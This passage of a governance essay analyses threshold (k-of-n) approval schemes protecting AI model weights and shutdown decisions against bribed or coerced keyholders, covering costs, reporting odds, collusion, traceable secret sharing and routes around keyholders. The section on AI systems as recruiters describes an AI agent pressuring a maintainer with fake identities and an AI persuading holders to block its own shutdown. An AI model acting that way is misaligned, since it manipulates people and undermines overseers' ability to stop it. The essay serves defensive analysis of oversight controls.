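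Different actions can also require different numbers of approvals. Suppose copying the weights takes four approvals out of five and a shutdown takes two. A buyer then needs four holders to force a copy or to block a shutdown, and either would cost $1.2 million. Forcing a needless shutdown takes two holders and would cost $600,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design for AI chips that enforce rules about their own use. The chip accepts a change to its rules only with enough valid signatures, and the number required can depend on the type of change. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) models a larger electorate in which one side supports authorising an AI agent and the other supports halting it. The model gives weight to the number of supporters, so broad support can authorise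 an action that a few wealthy opponents would reject.

Flexible rules create another vulnerability, because a change could alter who has to sign later changes. If copying the weights takes four signatures but changing the list of signers takes two, a buyer needs to corrupt only two keyholders, who can then add signers the buyer chooses. The rule for making changes therefore has to be at least as strict as the strictest other rule.

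Software can count the signatures reliably. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a system for halting AI agents, using three registered keyholders and 1,000 simulated decisions per scenario. The system rejected every request with too few signatures and caught attempts to count one holder's key twice. But the experiment tested only the code, which would have accepted valid signatures from bribed holders.

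### One report can end the attempt

Money is only part of the buyer's problem, because anyone the buyer approaches may report it. Suppose each keyholder accepts with probability a, reports with probability r, and otherwise refuses and tells nobody. After a silent refusal, the buyer can try someone else. The chance that an acceptance comes before a report is therefore a/(a + r). To win k people before anyone reports, the buyer has to succeed in this way k times, and the chance is at most

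(a/(a + r))^k

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the buyer never runs out of people to approach. The table uses invented values, a = 0.1 and r = 0.3. The last column gives the exact chance when there are only five holders and the buyer can approach each once.

| Holders the buyer needs | Upper limit | Exact chance with five holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 23% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 4.1% |
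| 3 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.03% |

These chances fall much faster than the cost rises. Under a 4-of-5 rule, forcing an action costs twice as much as blocking one, but with these numbers an attempt to block is about 120 times as likely to succeed.

Whether holders report an approach then matters more than their price. At $300,000 each, three holders would cost $900,000, which is within the budget that RAND's scale assigns to criminal syndicates. At ten times the price they would cost $9 million, still within the budget of an ordinary operation by a leading state agency. More money would not so easily stop holders from reporting. Even if an enormous offer persuaded everyone who would not report it, *a* would rise only to 0.7, and the chance of winning three holders in a row would be 0.7³, or 34 per cent. If *a* stayed at 0.1 and the company persuaded twice as many holders to report,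 the upper limit on the chance of winning three would fall from 1.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

A very large offer might also make people less likely to report it, because someone who is tempted may hesitate to call the police. It might instead frighten people into calling them. The Tesla employee reported an offer that started at $500,000, but one case isn't enough to tell which effect is more common.

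A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. If a manager ignores half of the reports, r is effectively 0.15 and the upper limit for three holders quadruples to 6.4 per cent. The company would need to warn the other keyholders quickly, and perhaps suspend the protected action until it knew who else the buyer had approached. Once the weights have been stolen, a report can help to catch the buyer but can't undo the theft.

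### Keyholders with something in common

Multiplying the chances makes sense only if the holders decide independently, and holders who share an employer, a government or a recruiter may not.

An employer that can replace any keyholder who refuses an instruction effectively controls all the keys. A buyer could then corrupt the manager who appoints the holders instead of the holders. If the same manager receives reports of suspicious approaches, those reports are worthless. Williams was in a similar position when he oversaw Trenchant's inquiry into his own thefts.

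A government can compel everyone in a company at once with an order, without paying or corrupting any keyholder. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order, but it withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A k-of-n rule inside the company would have been little help, because the order applied to the company itself.

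A shared recruiter is dangerous because colleagues know one another. At AT&T, Fahd paid early recruits to find others who might take bribes. Suppose a buyer has the usual 25 per cent chance of recruiting the first keyholder, who can then steer the buyer away from colleagues likely to report, so r falls from 0.3 to 0.05 for the next two. The upper limit on the chance of recruiting all three rises from 1.6 to about 11 per cent.

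A small chance that one person or government controls all the keyholders can outweigh the other risks. If that chance is 5 per cent, and the chance of corrupting three holders is otherwise at most 1.6 per cent, the total is about 6.5 per cent, most of it from common control. Adding a sixth or seventh holder from the same office would barely change the total.

Spreading the keys among countries is one possible remedy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that control over a chip's rules could rest with anyone from its owner to "a quorum of states". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that signatures from such a quorum could give states a lasting say in how others use AI. But under a 3-of-5 rule, three allied states can force any action without bribing anyone. Chips with these controls are also still proposals,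 and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative".

### AI systems as recruiters

An AI system could approach every keyholder itself, which would make it another shared recruiter. In four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted opinions on political issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. When participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, and most of the effect on opinions had faded by September 2026. The participants were also strangers taking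 paid surveys, and giving away a few pence is very different from betraying an employer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent under test used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. A keyholder's approval takes only a moment, so even short-lived persuasion could be enough. It would be most worrying if a system influenced the people deciding whether to shut it down, which *Resourced Authority* identifies as its central open problem. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the system would need to talk only two holders out of approving the shutdown. But a holder could report an AI system's approach just as they could any other, and a written conversation may be easier to save than a spoken one is to prove.

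### Catching people who sell their part of a key

Another way to split control is to divide the key itself. According to *Framing in Secret Sharing* (Slinko, Desmedt and Mo, 2021), the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed in 1979 that valuable data be divided among several servers, so that a thief who broke into some of them could not steal it and the owner could still recover it if some were lost. His method, secret sharing, gives each of n holders a share, and any k shares reveal the secret.

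For k = 2, the method needs only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the owner draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets the point at x = 1, where y is 10. The second gets 13 at x = 2, and the third gets 16 at x = 3. Any two points fix the line, and following it back to x = 0 reveals the 7. One point alone fits a line through any secret at all. For larger values of k, the owner uses a curve that takes k points to fix. (Real schemes also use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, so that a single share does not even hint at the secret's size.)

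A holder can sell a share without using it. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises online and offers $100 for each share. The buyer asks for a version of the share processed to remove anything that identifies the seller. Even if the secret's owner later finds this version, she can't prove in court who supplied it, because she could have produced it herself.

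In the acceptance condition, the seller's chance of punishment, p, is then close to zero. The seller's moral reluctance, m, may also be low. The buyer learns nothing from one share if nobody else sells, and will get the secret anyway if many others do, in which case an honest holder only misses out on $100. A k-of-n rule can therefore make each holder feel less responsible, even though the holders together protect something very valuable.

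Goyal and colleagues designed traceable secret sharing to raise p. Part of each share is known only to its holder, so a dishonest owner cannot fabricate evidence against an honest holder. The other part carries information about a secret that only the owner knows, which lets her search what the buyer collected for traces of the seller. The scheme guarantees only a meaningful chance that this tracing succeeds. If it does, the owner gets the seller's name and evidence that a judge can check.

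The shares in the 2021 scheme were too large to be practical, because their size grew with the square of the secret's size. In 2024, Boneh, Partap and Rotem published a scheme whose shares are only twice the size of the secret. They also changed the model of the sale, so that the sellers put their shares into a program that reveals the secret when someone supplies the missing ones (Hoffmann, *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*). An investigator who obtains the program feeds it test shares and works out from its outputs whose shares it contains. The aim is to identify at least one seller (Farràs and Guiot, *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*, 2025).

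A careful seller can get round this. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the investigator has to query the program twice, so a program that destroys itself after one use would protect the seller. It proposes tying each share to its holder's identity and making buyers' software check it before use. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all the earlier work, and offers stronger definitions and schemes that meet them. But the investigator still needs to obtain what the buyer bought, which may never happen if the buyer is a foreign intelligence agency.

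Tracing also stops working once k holders collude, because they can reconstruct the key together and hand over only the key, which contains none of their shares. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), a version for quantum information, has the same restriction. Tracing is most useful against a buyer who collects shares one at a time, because the first seller has to worry that the buyer will be caught before finding the other sellers.

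For actions that need signatures, an accountable threshold signature can identify everyone who approved, as Li and colleagues explain. Bribed holders could still approve a theft together, but each could be identified afterwards. This raises the price of bribing holders to force an action but not the price of bribing them to block one, because a holder bribed to block a shutdown only has to refuse to sign.

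Other cryptographers have tried to turn the colluders against each other. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) proposed "secret sharing with snitching", which lets a colluder prove to a judge that others took part. This puts the colluders in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each may fear that another will report first. A later summary from the cryptographers' association IACR (2025) says that the guarantee holds only if no large coalition of people trust one another. Keyholders who have worked in the same team for years might well be such a coalition.

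Colluders can also use automated contracts to penalize anyone who reports the scheme. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no protocol is unconditionally secure against this, even if reports are anonymous and identify everyone involved. Under the paper's own protocol, a small deposit can protect the secret even when the colluders put up a deposit roughly k times as large. If k is 3, a $10,000 deposit would protect against colluders who put up about $30,000. A state could easily put up more than that, so the deposits for a key over a valuable AI system would have to be large.

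### Whether the prices in the cases apply to keyholders

None of the insiders in the seven cases held a key over an advanced AI system, and there are good reasons to expect keyholders to cost more. There would be few of them, so a buyer could not keep trying replacements as in Indore. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a buyer who fails with two keyholders can no longer get the four needed. The remaining holders could also demand a share of what the key is worth, as the Peruvian television channel did.

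A keyholder would also usually know what the key controls, whereas Roque may not have understood what his login gave access to. Someone whose job is to approve copying model weights is very unlikely to make that mistake unless the buyer disguises the request. A holder who believes a transfer is a routine backup would approve it without a bribe, so each holder should have an independent way to check what they are approving.

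Monitoring should be easier too. Google had to spot Ding's uploads among millions of routine events, but a company might approve copying its weights only a few times a month, so someone could check every request.

High pay is a weaker reason for optimism. If bribes scaled with pay, the ratio of Williams's first contract to his 2024 pay implies that a keyholder earning $1 million a year would cost about $310,000, close to the figure in the table. But Williams volunteered, and the recorded prices leave out everyone who refused. A buyer needs only the keyholders who would accept the least, but in a group of five whom the company chose for their reliability, all five might refuse any offer.

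However, control over a leading AI system could be worth far more than anything in these cases, so a buyer would spend more on finding weaknesses, waiting for a keyholder to get into difficulty and trying again after a failure. Bribes of $1.2 million are about 0.1% of the $1 billion budget in RAND's highest category.

States can also lower the price in ways that few criminals can. If the promise of a job and a safe home abroad, like Alzabarah's, cut the hypothetical engineer's potential loss from $1.5 million to $500,000, the threshold would fall from $300,000 to $100,000, and bribing four such holders would cost $400,000. Loyalty or threats could lower the threshold further, and a holder who fears for relatives abroad may be too afraid to report the approach.

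The most serious objection is that a buyer may not need to bribe the keyholders. Forcing an action costs as much as bribing the k cheapest keyholders or using the cheapest way around them, whichever is less. The thieves in Brazil bribed a supplier's technician rather than the bank executives with access to the reserve accounts.

An AI company would have its own equivalents of that technician. An administrator may be able to issue a new key when a holder loses one. An engineer may maintain the program that counts approvals, and support staff may reset the holders' accounts. If one of these people would abuse their access for $50,000, an attacker would not need to spend $1.2 million bribing four keyholders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions who should control an off switch for AI and how to protect its infrastructure from human hackers or a misaligned AI.

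The Brazilian case therefore seems a better guide than the prices paid to better-placed insiders. Before a company spends more on making its keyholders harder to corrupt, it should find out who could single-handedly replace a key or change the software. It could put those actions under the same k-of-n rule, but that would slow ordinary maintenance, and under a 4-of-5 rule, losing two keys would lock the company out of its own system.
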